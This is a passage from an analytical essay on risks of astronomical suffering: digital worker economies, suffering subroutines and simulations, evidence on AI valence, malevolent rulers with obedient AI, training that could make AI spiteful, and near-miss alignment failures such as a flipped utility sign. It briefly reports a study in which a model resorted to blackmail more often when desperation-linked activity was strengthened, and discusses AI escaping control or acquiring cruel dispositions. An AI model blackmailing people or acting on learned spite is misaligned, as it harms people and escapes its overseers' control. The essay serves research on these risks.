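Digital workers could soon become far more numerous than human ones. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind quickly and exactly. If owners kept adding copies for as long as each one earned more than it cost to run, wages would fall towards the cost of running a mind. Owners would also have a reason to delete an older mind once a newer one could earn more on the same hardware. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human brain, and would then live through thousands of years of work in one calendar year.

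Low wages and short lives wouldn't by themselves make these workers miserable, but Bostrom has suggested that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulated human brains to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on economic pressure happening to promote wellbeing, and that he gives no reason for optimism if it doesn't.

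An AI might also create sentient workers inside its own systems. Researchers use the term *suffering subroutines* for component programs that can suffer while carrying out a task. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear prompts an urge to escape, while positive emotions encourage exploration and help individuals build skills and relationships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have plenty of use for negative emotions and little for positive ones. Its workers could then have bad experiences and almost no good ones. However, the theory describes people and may not apply to minds designed for a single job.

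Many AI systems already learn by reinforcement, in which a program receives a number, sometimes negative, after it acts and adjusts its behaviour to get higher totals. Baumann reasons that because pain evolved in animals, learning may be more efficient with negative signals, and suggests that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners might be able to suffer.

Negative rewards are poor evidence that a program suffers. Suppose a program makes 100 decisions and receives 0 for each correct one and −1 for each mistake. If its designers add 10 to every reward, it receives 10 and 9 instead. Every strategy's total rises by exactly 1,000, so the best strategy stays the same even though no reward is negative. The sign does affect behaviour when the program can decide how long the task lasts, because a program that loses a point at every step scores higher by finishing quickly, while one that gains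 a point scores higher by taking longer. Even then, the important moral question is whether the program has an internal state that works like pain and feels like something.

There may still be a practical reason to use both positive and negative signals. Suppose stronger signals take more resources to send, and a warehouse robot usually sorts 100 parcels an hour but sometimes manages 98 or 103. A reward of one unit per parcel needs a signal of about 100 every hour. If the designers treat 100 parcels as normal, they can send nothing after most hours, +3 after an hour with 103 parcels and −2 after an hour with 98. If such signals were felt, this would be a reason to expect both pleasure and pain, but not to expect more pain than pleasure.

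### Simulations, games and wildlife

Simulated minds might suffer because suffering is part of what is being simulated. Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for harm to minds inside a computation. He considers an AI that studies human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, putting them in various situations and then destroying them. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to estimate what other civilisations it could meet. DiGiovanni observes that agents with very different goals would have a reason to run detailed simulations, because detail improves forecasts, and that the same detail might make the simulated creatures sentient.

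Avoiding suffering could be especially hard here, because a simulation of evolution without hunger or predation would produce the wrong results. For many questions, though, the agent might be able to use a coarser model. It is also uncertain how many detailed simulations the agent would run, since it would usually learn less from each repetition.

Entertainment might create sentient victims too. Sotala and Gloor point out that players of computer games routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled characters. If the characters in a future game could feel, one player might cause far more suffering than any individual could today. Baumann notes that violent games and films are victimless only as long as they are fictional. A character that screams convincingly but feels nothing would probably satisfy most players and might take less computing power, so avoiding the suffering seems to require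 little sacrifice. Some players might still want the pain to be real, but their motive would be cruelty. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) adds customer service and marketing to the trivial purposes for which companies might run distressing simulations.

Spreading wildlife is the one proposed case that doesn't depend on digital minds. Future people might make other planets habitable and stock them with animals, or send microbes to barren planets and let life evolve there. DiGiovanni argues that if they left the animals to hunger, disease and predators, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. He thinks the incentive to do this may be fairly weak, because digital minds could serve most purposes better. But some people value undisturbed nature for its own sake. They might see any intervention to help the animals as spoiling what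 they set out to create, so they would have to give up much of what they value to prevent the suffering.

### Whether digital minds could suffer

Except for wildlife, all of these cases require software that can suffer. Such software would have to be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experiences, and some of those experiences would have to feel bad. Philosophers call the second property valence. A conscious being with no good or bad feelings would perceive the world but could not suffer.

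Philosophers disagree about whether software can be conscious. Biological naturalists think consciousness is a biological phenomenon and doubt that a computer could have it. Computational functionalists think the right computations would produce it on any hardware. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that research is unlikely to resolve this, and that researchers should look for valence instead. He compares the problem to colour vision in sharks, which lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. Without settling whether sharks are conscious, we can conclude that they don't experience colour. In the same way, an AI with no states that would feel bad if they were conscious can't be suffering. Finding such states would show only that the AI would suffer if it were conscious.

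Several studies published in 2026 claim to have found states of this kind in language models. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad*, reviews three of them:

- Researchers at Anthropic recorded a model's internal activity as it read stories about 171 different emotions. The main dimension along which the emotions differed matched human ratings of how pleasant they are, with a correlation of 0.81. When the researchers strengthened the activity associated with desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often.
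- Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The models' answers were fairly consistent, and larger models were more consistent. But the correlation with the models' own ratings of their happiness was only moderate, at 0.47 on average across 42 models.
- Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze, with a reward for reaching some tiles and a penalty for reaching others. They then identified an internal dimension that they interpret as a measure of how well things are going for the model.

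Williams accepts that these internal states exist and affect behaviour, but he doesn't think the studies show that they work like pleasure and pain. A model might instead be judging which conversation was better, or playing a character who would have enjoyed it. One reason for doubt is that the Anthropic study found no significant representations reserved for the assistant's own emotions. The model used the same ones for users and for characters in stories. A novelist can likewise represent a character's grief in order to write about it without feeling grief.

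*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that language models represent harm directed at themselves and act on it, while *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that they lack any equivalent of biological drives and feelings. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) treats welfare-like states as a safety matter whatever their moral status, since they would affect what a model does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that language agents, which are language models equipped to plan and pursue goals, already have wellbeing, but it doesn't claim the argument is conclusive.

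In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience. They put the chance of someone creating such a system at 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, they expected digital minds' total capacity for good or bad experience to match that of a billion humans within five years of its arrival. They disagreed about whether these minds would be better off existing, but leaned slightly towards yes. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who already thought the subject important.

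*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) summarises a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, whose median estimates of the chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2034 were 25–30%. In the survey for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), however, about half of both practitioners and the public strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the scientific evidence weighs tentatively against consciousness in current systems, while the public has become more willing to attribute it to them. Survey results probably depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. They suggest that the possibility is too widely accepted to dismiss, but they don't show whether future AI workers would suffer.

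How much suffering there could be also depends on which processes can suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that if very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would create enormous numbers of them without trying. Suffering might be rare if it requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model.

### Whether efficient minds would need to suffer

Even if software can suffer, the most efficient software may not. Shulman and Bostrom argue that human pain reflects our evolutionary history. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal can do it nearly as much good, so evolution may have produced pains more intense than any pleasure. Boredom and hunger also limit how long pleasures last. An engineered mind wouldn't need to inherit these traits. Its designers could let it feel pleasure for much longer, and perhaps motivate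 it with differences between more and less pleasant states rather than with pain. The philosopher David Pearce calls these differences "gradients of bliss".

Brian Tomasik is unsure whether minds could work without pain. Even if they could, he thinks our robot descendants are unlikely to be altruistic enough to build them, as he writes in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* on his website Reducing Suffering. His argument is strongest if the painless design needs more resources. If it needs the same or fewer, nobody would have to be altruistic to build it, although someone would still have to discover it before a worse design became entrenched.

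Sotala and Gloor discuss a separate argument by Shulman that a future civilisation might devote some resources to producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. If maximal pleasure and maximal suffering take the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure would probably leave more happiness than suffering overall. But that wouldn't prevent an s-risk, since vast numbers of suffering workers could exist alongside even more happy minds. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, 80,000 Hours similarly observes that recent atrocities have taken place amid great abundance.

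### AI with goals unrelated to minds

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an AI with a random goal would leave any suffering behind, because very few of the possible ways to arrange matter are suffering minds. If an AI filled the galaxy with paperclips, or wanted only for everything in its field of view to be white, the result would almost certainly contain no minds, except possibly the AI itself. He compares alignment to throwing darts at a board where the bullseye is very good, some areas around it are very bad, and missing the board, as an AI with a random goal would, scores zero.

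The argument works better for the finished paperclips than for the process of making them. Such an AI might still need workers, learning systems or simulations of rivals, and whether those involve suffering depends on which designs use the fewest resources, not on how many arrangements of matter contain suffering. Byrnes could answer that insentient tools would be more efficient for a superintelligence. That seems likely for routine work, since a machine can stamp out paperclips without being sentient. It's less clear for tasks that demand flexible learning, or for simulations of creatures that would themselves be sentient. Once its research was finished, the AI might have little use for either, and any suffering would then largely end.

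Byrnes also expects developers to try to give AI goals that resemble what people want, so a completely random goal is unlikely. But many things people want involve sentient beings, and people often pay little attention to how those beings fare.

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) argues that governments and AI developers seriously neglect the risk of large-scale suffering. It discusses three sources of such suffering: people misusing AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully pursues flawed human values. It considers the third especially overlooked. An AI that adopted today's values might expand factory farming, spread wild animals or create suffering software, and then lock those practices in. The paper recommends that policymakers assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep the systems under responsible human control,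 and cooperate internationally around compassionate values.

Some evidence supports Leighton and Veldran. Alistair Stewart, in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, reports that he and Ronen Bar examined intergovernmental frameworks for AI and found that they systematically excluded animals' interests. The few that mentioned animals usually treated them as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem. Caviola and Saad knew of no government that had a plan for the emergence of digital minds. *The case for suffering focused AI governance* likewise describes suffering as comparatively neglected in the field. But neglect doesn't show that the outcome is likely. Leighton and Veldran would need evidence about costs and future values to show how probable their scenarios are.

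### How likely and how severe

This pathway is most likely if agents have a lasting need for huge numbers of minds, if the useful designs can suffer, and if painless alternatives cost more than the agents will pay. Spreading wildlife to other planets, by contrast, requires only someone who wants to do it. Of these three conditions, the first is the easiest to imagine, because cheap labour is useful for almost any goal. The science is least settled on the second. Better engineering could quickly lower the cost of painless designs, so research into them might prevent a great deal of suffering if it came before painful designs became standard. Research into whether workers suffer could also make people more willing to pay for painless designs.

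Severity depends on how many minds there are, how much time they experience, and how badly they suffer. Agents would have no reason to make the suffering as intense as possible, as a coercer might, and a worker in agony would probably do its job badly. But there could be many more victims than under coercion. If 10²⁰ workers each suffered one unit, the total would be 100 times greater than if a coercer inflicted 1,000 units on each of 10¹⁵ victims.

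Punishments also use up resources, which gives a coercer a reason to limit them, whereas workers produce resources. An owner who profits from suffering workers can use the profits to create more of them, so the suffering could grow with the economy until available resources limited it. Stopping it would require finding a cheaper alternative or persuading the owner to give up some of the profit.

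## Deliberate cruelty by malevolent actors

A ruler who wants people to suffer has no use for a painless alternative, whereas an owner whose digital workers suffer will replace them with painless ones if those cost less. Better bargaining wouldn't help much with such a ruler either. Preventing this kind of harm requires keeping him from gaining power or limiting what he can do with it.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) makes the argument that most later work on this pathway builds on. It argues that people with strongly malevolent traits, which dispose them to harm others or disregard their welfare, often seek and gain power. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, could make their rule permanent and let them cause far more suffering than any past tyrant could.

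### Measuring malevolence

Althaus and Baumann describe malevolence with the Dark Tetrad, a set of four personality traits. Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends, along with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth. Narcissism combines an inflated sense of self-importance with a need for admiration. Psychopathy involves callousness, boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

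People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others. When Paulhus and Williams introduced the first three as the "Dark Triad" in 2002, they found correlations between 0.25 and 0.50 in a sample of students. Even at 0.50, one trait accounts for only a quarter of the variation in another. Moshagen and colleagues (2018) proposed that a single tendency, which they call the Dark Factor, underlies all such traits, much as general intelligence underlies scores on different mental tests.

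The traits come in degrees, so estimates of how many people have them depend on where researchers draw the line. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general population are psychopaths, with a margin of error from 1.6% to 7.9%. When they used only the Psychopathy Checklist, a standard clinical test, the estimate fell to 1.2%. The estimated rate of narcissistic personality disorder was 6.2% in a survey of 43,093 Americans, but the figure from the same survey fell to 1.0% in a later review that included only symptoms that caused distress or impairment.

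Clinical tests may also miss the most dangerous people. The Psychopathy Checklist covers cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, but also impulsiveness, angry reactions and lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are cruel and manipulative but not impulsive, since they can plan ahead and stay out of prison. Such people rarely see a therapist and have strong reasons to hide their traits. *Reimagining malevolence* adds that measuring traits one at a time may put too much weight on extreme scores, and that moderate levels may matter too.

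Althaus and Baumann want tests for malevolence that a clever candidate can't cheat. Anyone can lie on a questionnaire, and a charming manipulator may have fooled the friends and colleagues who vouch for him. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but researchers would have to calibrate them on people with a diagnosis, who are probably unlike the ones who avoid detection. Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 malevolent candidates and 95 harmless ones. A positive result may be a reason to look more closely at someone, but it's poor grounds for banning them from office.

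### How such people reach power

Malevolent people such as Hitler, Mao and Stalin have won power, but these cases don't show how often this happens. Althaus and Baumann say only that malevolent people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a short Dark Factor questionnaire to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. We can infer little about heads of government from either result, and students may differ from candidates in other ways, such as age.

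A modest advantage would be enough to produce such figures. If 4% of adults were highly malevolent and each was three times as likely as anyone else to reach high office, they would hold about 11% of high offices. The advantage is probably larger in an unstable dictatorship, where people reluctant to betray or murder their rivals tend to lose. But the same traits can hold people back. Coid and colleagues (2019) linked psychopathy, especially its impulsive side, to imprisonment and homelessness.

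It's also hard to tell how much a leader's personality matters. Political instability and extremist ideology may explain most atrocities, and power may make ordinary people crueller. Althaus and Baumann accept that ideology has plausibly mattered more than personality. But they argue that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, and that malevolent people are drawn to violent ideologies. They also admit that historians may notice signs of cruelty more readily in leaders who caused disasters. They argue for working on personality partly because few people do, while tens of millions already oppose dangerous ideologies or defend the rule of law.

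### What AI would add

Every past tyrant depended on soldiers to follow his orders and officials to run his prisons, and any of them might refuse or join a plot against him. An AI workforce that obeyed one person would remove this constraint, so that person could seize a country and hold it without anyone else's loyalty.

Past tyrants eventually died, but Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin with aligned AI and mind uploading, which would copy his mind into a computer and might let him live indefinitely. With no rivals left, nobody could stop him from acting on any sadistic wish. If digital minds can suffer, he could also create as many victims as his computers could run.

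This scenario requires alignment to succeed, at least in the narrow sense that the AI does what its controller wants. An AI that ignored its controller could still cause a catastrophe, but the controller couldn't use it to inflict suffering deliberately. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later work that Althaus co-wrote, concludes that the worst futures may come from people misusing obedient AI rather than from AI that escapes control. It therefore recommends preventing AI-enabled coups, protecting AI systems from theft and controlling access to computing power.

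Malevolent people could also shape the future without ruling. Some AI alignment methods rely on a person's judgements to train increasingly capable systems, and the first people to become digital minds might have enormous influence over later ones. Althaus and Baumann suggest screening both groups for malevolence.

### Motives for cruelty

Malevolent people don't all want the same thing, and what they want affects whether anything could persuade them to stop.

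| Motive | What the person wants | What might end the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | Suffering itself, at least in some contexts | Loss of power |
| Hatred of an outgroup | Harm to a particular group | No longer seeing the group as an enemy |
| Retribution | Suffering for wrongdoers | Deciding that they are innocent or have suffered enough |
| Ideological fanaticism | Total victory for a doctrine | Defeat or loss of faith |
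| Indifference | Something unrelated to suffering | A cheap enough alternative |

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Fanatics often sacrifice themselves for their cause, whereas people with strong dark traits tend to be self-centred. The two groups overlap because the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits, even if many followers are ordinary people looking for meaning.

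Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. The exceptions are Leopold II's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War. They estimate that fanatical actors caused 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period, or about 174 million. The classifications are rough, and Althaus and his co-authors point out that they aren't historians.

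They counted only intentional killing, which leaves out accidental famines and pandemics, because they think technology should gradually remove accidental harm and the future will depend more on what powerful agents want for its own sake. They also excluded factory farming, for methodological and practical reasons, although they call it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. Factory farming is awkward for their forecast, because the suffering it causes is mostly a side effect and has grown with technology.

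Retribution may be the most worrying of these motives, since many ordinary people endorse it. Althaus and his co-authors asked 1,084 people in several countries whether, if hell doesn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did.

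One percent of humanity is about 80 million people. The survey averaged at most about 180 respondents per country, so each country's figure could easily be off by five percentage points. Agreeing with a statement also has no consequences, and many respondents might recoil from the reality. Still, they gave consistent answers to three separate questions, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the result.

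In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus discusses the worry that deliberate cruelty may persist even if humanity uses its future wealth and safety to think carefully about its values before acting on them, as some people hope it will. A ruler with time to reflect might lose interest in revenge. But fanatics may believe that making wrongdoers suffer is morally good, so they might still endorse it after reflection, or refuse to reflect at all.

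### Sadism and spite

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2025) distinguishes sadism from spite and defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, at least in some contexts. This is broader than the psychologists' definition, because it includes someone who takes no pleasure in the suffering but thinks the victim deserves it. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions.

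If a rival AI wants paperclips but feels nothing, a spiteful agent might destroy its paperclips, while a sadistic agent would gain nothing by doing so and would look for a victim that can feel. When the victim is human, spite and sadism usually lead to the same acts, because people strongly prefer not to suffer. Buhler notes that surveys have found a correlation between sadism and spite, though they may provide little evidence about kinds of sadism that don't involve going against anyone's wishes.

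The distinction matters for prevention because some spite may be useful. An agent that retaliates only when it benefits from doing so invites others to exploit it, whereas one that wants to hit back may deter them. Developers might therefore want an AI to be able to punish a treaty violation even when doing so leaves it worse off, but never to want anyone to suffer. Training it to avoid all such punishment might remove the deterrent, and rewarding punishment without looking at the motive might encourage sadism.

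Spite also makes war more likely. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, war was worth 40 to country A and 20 to country B on average, so both preferred any split that gave A between 40 and 80. Suppose each country instead values an outcome at what it gets minus half of what its rival gets. Both then prefer a split to war only if it gives A between about 53 and 67. If each country cared as much about its rival's loss as about its own gain, no split would leave both better off than fighting.

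### How AI systems could acquire a taste for harm

Malevolence could come from AI as well as from cruel people. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychopathy and sadism evolved in some humans, presumably because they were sometimes useful. AI training also keeps whatever works, so it could produce similar dispositions by accident.

Competition is one way this could happen. Suppose developers train two agents together and keep the one with the higher score. An agent that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 5 gains 4 points relative to that rival. With ten agents, the same attack on one rival lowers the average of the other nine by only about 0.6, so the attacker loses about 0.4 relative to that average. Spite therefore helps an agent most when it has few competitors, or when one act harms many of them. If developers judged each agent by its own total score instead, giving up a point would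 never help the agent by itself.

Biologists have studied the same effect in evolution, where a trait spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than their competitors do. Knowlton and Parker published a formal analysis of indiscriminate spite in 1979. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), a study of the ultimatum game, cites later work on spite in small populations, through reputation and in changing networks. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing a low offer is spiteful in the biologist's sense because both players lose money, but a population that refuses low offers will tend to receive fairer ones. Forber and Smead called their 2014 paper on the subject *The evolution of fairness through spite*. So an environment that teaches AI systems to insist on fairness could also teach them to accept losses in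 order to harm others.

A second advantage of spite, according to Macé and colleagues, is that it makes threats believable. In the extortion example, if the coercer carried out the punishment, it lost 5 units and the target lost 200, so it had to commit itself in advance. A coercer that valued each unit of the target's loss at more than a fortieth of a unit would carry out the punishment willingly. Training could favour such agents if others gave in to them more often.

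An AI might also learn vengefulness by imitating people who retaliate with no benefit to themselves. Or it could learn a rule that is sensible in training but leads to terrible behaviour in new situations. Suppose a group of agents learns to cooperate because each would punish any cheat forever. While nobody cheats, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects it for being far too harsh. After deployment, an agent might meet a cheat, or mistake an honest partner for one, and carry out the punishment. The malicious personas that language models sometimes adopt are another possible source of cruelty, but they are more closely related to alignment that goes wrong.

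The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test whether training AI models by reinforcement on constant-sum games makes them spiteful more generally. In these games, the players' scores always add up to the same total, so a player can gain only what the other loses. An AI that wants a high score therefore plays them exactly like one that wants its opponent to do badly. Their choices could differ in other games. If offered either 5 points each or 4 points for itself and none for the other player, the first AI would choose 5 points each, and the second might not. The Center had not published results when it described this work in its 2025 review, so the work gives no evidence yet either way.

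Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could judge agents by absolute rather than relative performance, replace constant-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and remove needless retaliation from the examples that models imitate. These changes might take little effort, but nobody knows whether they would affect the goals an advanced AI ends up with. A misaligned AI might keep some of the motives it learned early in training, or its goals might have little to do with them. The researchers are not confident that developers could make a misaligned AI less spiteful.

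### Objections

Buhler himself thinks that, by default, an agent is very unlikely to create astronomical suffering out of sadism. Macé and colleagues find that a general wish to do great harm to others, whatever the circumstances, is rare in humans. But wishes to hurt particular people are common. In a public dataset of Dark Factor questionnaires with more than 37,000 respondents, almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and about 21% agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. The argument about sadism therefore requires a ruler who would act on such wishes at enormous scale, though not one who hates everyone. A questionnaire can't show how many people would do that.

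Most of the harm done by dictators was a means to an end. Stalin's secret police tortured prisoners to make them confess to invented treason, and terror kept possible opponents quiet. A ruler with perfect surveillance and an obedient AI workforce would need neither confessions nor terror, so the technology that makes his rule permanent could also remove his main reason for cruelty. Althaus and Baumann's examples of personal sadism partly counter this argument, since a sadistic ruler would still have a reason to be cruel. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film of it again and again. But the film showed only a few deaths, and the killing of millions served political and ideological aims.

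Retribution and fanaticism seem more likely than personal sadism to produce suffering on an astronomical scale. A sadist who wants to watch has limited time and attention, so a small number of victims might satisfy him, whereas someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve pain has a reason to punish every one of them. However, a ruler with Buhler's broader kind of sadism might want as much suffering as possible.

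Institutions also constrain cruel people. Democracies accounted for less than 3% of the deaths from mass violence that Althaus and his co-authors counted. They identify only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and these states together have about 0.5% of the world's economic output. They also argue that open societies have a growing advantage because dogmatism slows science and fanatics make poor allies.

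In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociologist objected that liberal states have caused atrocities too. Western governments encouraged the massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism largely drove these killings, and that officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public because the operations violated the system's own principles. Another participant doubted this defence, since communists also explain away their crimes as departures from their principles. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a free press and independent courts do expose abuses. But the exposure came after the killings, and if a cruel ruler had locked in his power, nobody could correct the abuses even once they were known. Someone who used AI to seize power inside a rich democracy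 would also inherit its resources, so the present weakness of fanatical states is only partly reassuring.

Another objection, raised by Buhler, is that studying sadism, or merely drawing attention to it, may spread the ideas that encourage it. If sadistic catastrophes are very unlikely, even a little publicity could do more harm than good. He also suggests that publicity might help, for example by persuading people with sadistic tendencies to overcome them. He has no data, and asks whether historical records or experiments could show what happens when such traits become well known. Until there is such evidence, it seems wiser to work on measures that don't require vivid descriptions of cruelty, such as limits on how much power one person can hold over an AI system. Althaus and Baumann similarly thought it would be premature to advocate publicly for one of their own proposals, selecting embryos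 against malevolent traits, partly because a government could use the same technique to breed out rebelliousness.

### Likelihood and scale

The likelihood depends first on how many people share control. Concentrating power makes it less likely that any leader is malevolent, but makes a malevolent leader far more dangerous. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 11% of those in high office are highly malevolent. A single ruler drawn at random from that group would have an 11% chance of being malevolent. If ten independently chosen leaders shared control, the chance that at least one was malevolent would be about 69%, but that leader would have to persuade the others or act with only his own resources.

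Most people with strong dark traits would probably not want to torture anyone forever, so an s-risk is much less likely than a malevolent ruler. A ruler who did would also have to keep wanting it for a very long time and control AI that carries it out. If powers with different values divided space, even a small share could be enough for astronomical suffering. Half a percent of ten million galaxies is 50,000 galaxies, and a fanatical group might keep its share permanently.

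Deliberate cruelty could cause more intense suffering than the other pathways described so far. An employer wants work from his victims and an extortionist would rather not punish, but someone who wants suffering has a reason to make it severe and no reason to end it. Suppose a ruler kept 80 million people, the 1% from the survey, alive in torment for a billion years. That would be 8 × 10¹⁶ years of suffering, more than 20,000 times as many years as all humans have ever lived, if the roughly 100 billion people in history lived for 30 years on average. The ruler would not need to settle other planets or create new victims, but he would need some way to keep his existing victims alive.

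## Alignment that almost succeeds: sign errors, distorted values and malicious personas

Developers could also create an s-risk by almost succeeding at giving an AI good values. Suppose they want it to fill a galaxy with happy people. If training fails completely, the AI might fill the galaxy with paperclips, but if training almost succeeds, it might fill the galaxy with people and be wrong about what makes them happy. This second outcome would be a near miss, though in accident reports the term means an incident that could have hurt someone but didn't.

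### Why an indifferent AI may do less harm

An AI whose goals have nothing to do with minds would cause suffering only through what it builds to achieve those goals, such as workers and simulations. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, points out that the things such an AI is trying to make don't contain much suffering in any of the usual scenarios. Paperclips feel nothing, and Byrnes argues that the same is true of almost anything else an AI with a random goal might want. A near-miss AI could want minds, and if it always wanted more of them, it would spend most of its resources on making them.

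If an indifferent AI uses 1% of its resources on machinery, and 1% of that machinery can suffer, then 0.01% of its resources go into suffering. A near-miss AI that uses 99% of its resources on miserable minds would put 9,900 times as much into suffering.

Gloor's argument has an exception. An AI that only wanted to protect a single paperclip, or to keep its own reward signal high, would have almost no use for a galaxy's resources except in defence, research and simulations. If those processes involved suffering, there could be far more of it than under an AI that needed every atom for paperclips.

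In an essay on near misses on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik writes that many near-miss AIs could plausibly cause much more suffering than a paperclip maker, because they would create creatures like those people sympathise with. He also gives reasons a near miss might cause less suffering. A near-miss AI might have absorbed enough human values to avoid the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maker would simulate people in unbearable pain if that were useful. And an AI with a distorted idea of sentience might create fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned one.

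### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik describes two near misses. In *SignFlip*, an AI contains a perfect copy of humanity's utility function, V, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then hits the computer's memory and changes V to −V. The AI now minimises V and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment and death, which is by definition the worst possible outcome by human standards.

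Engineers can protect memory against cosmic rays, so Tomasik worries somewhat more about human mistakes, such as a dropped minus sign, though independent teams could check for those too. He illustrates the problem with an email from the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked the IT staff whether a security warning was real. Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email", having meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

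In *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Gloor describes a similar case, in which the conditions an AI considers good for its creatures are bad for them because of a programming mistake or loophole. He also describes AIs that value minds in the right way but act disastrously because of some other basic flaw, such as a bad decision theory.

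Tomasik expects suffering to be vastly less dense in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip, because the AI in SignFlip designs for suffering, while in MisconfiguredMinds it is a by-product. A depressed mind still has many features that don't contribute to its suffering. An AI that minimised human values would remove them, along with any moments of relief. If MisconfiguredMinds produced a thousandth as much suffering from the same resources, it would have to be a thousand times as likely as SignFlip to contribute as much expected suffering. It may well be that much more likely, since developers have many more chances to make a mistake when specifying a concept as vague as happiness than when setting a sign.

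Spreading good values can backfire in both cases. If campaigners persuaded people to care about insects before a SignFlip, the AI would have a reason to torment astronomical numbers of insects. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for animals could increase the number of minds. Tomasik notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power that simulates one person might simulate 28 cows. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a person's would consider 28 miserable cows worse than two miserable people.

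The kind of ethics that developers give the AI also affects what a near miss would produce:

| What the AI's ethics count | SignFlip | MisconfiguredMinds |
|---|---|---|
| Only suffering (negative utilitarianism) | As much suffering as possible | Little risk, since the AI has no wish to fill space with minds |
| Happiness and suffering (classical utilitarianism) | As much suffering as possible | Vast numbers of defective minds |
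| Only happiness ("positive" utilitarianism) | No happiness, but no drive to create suffering | Vast numbers of defective minds |

An AI that cared only about happiness would be the safest of these in SignFlip but among the most dangerous in MisconfiguredMinds, so developers can't avoid near misses just by choosing the right ethics.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses SignFlip to ask whether giving an AI a concern for suffering could do more harm than good. Suppose the future will on average contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that cares about suffering can then remove at most that millionth if it works as intended, but if its goals flip, it will create as much suffering as it can.

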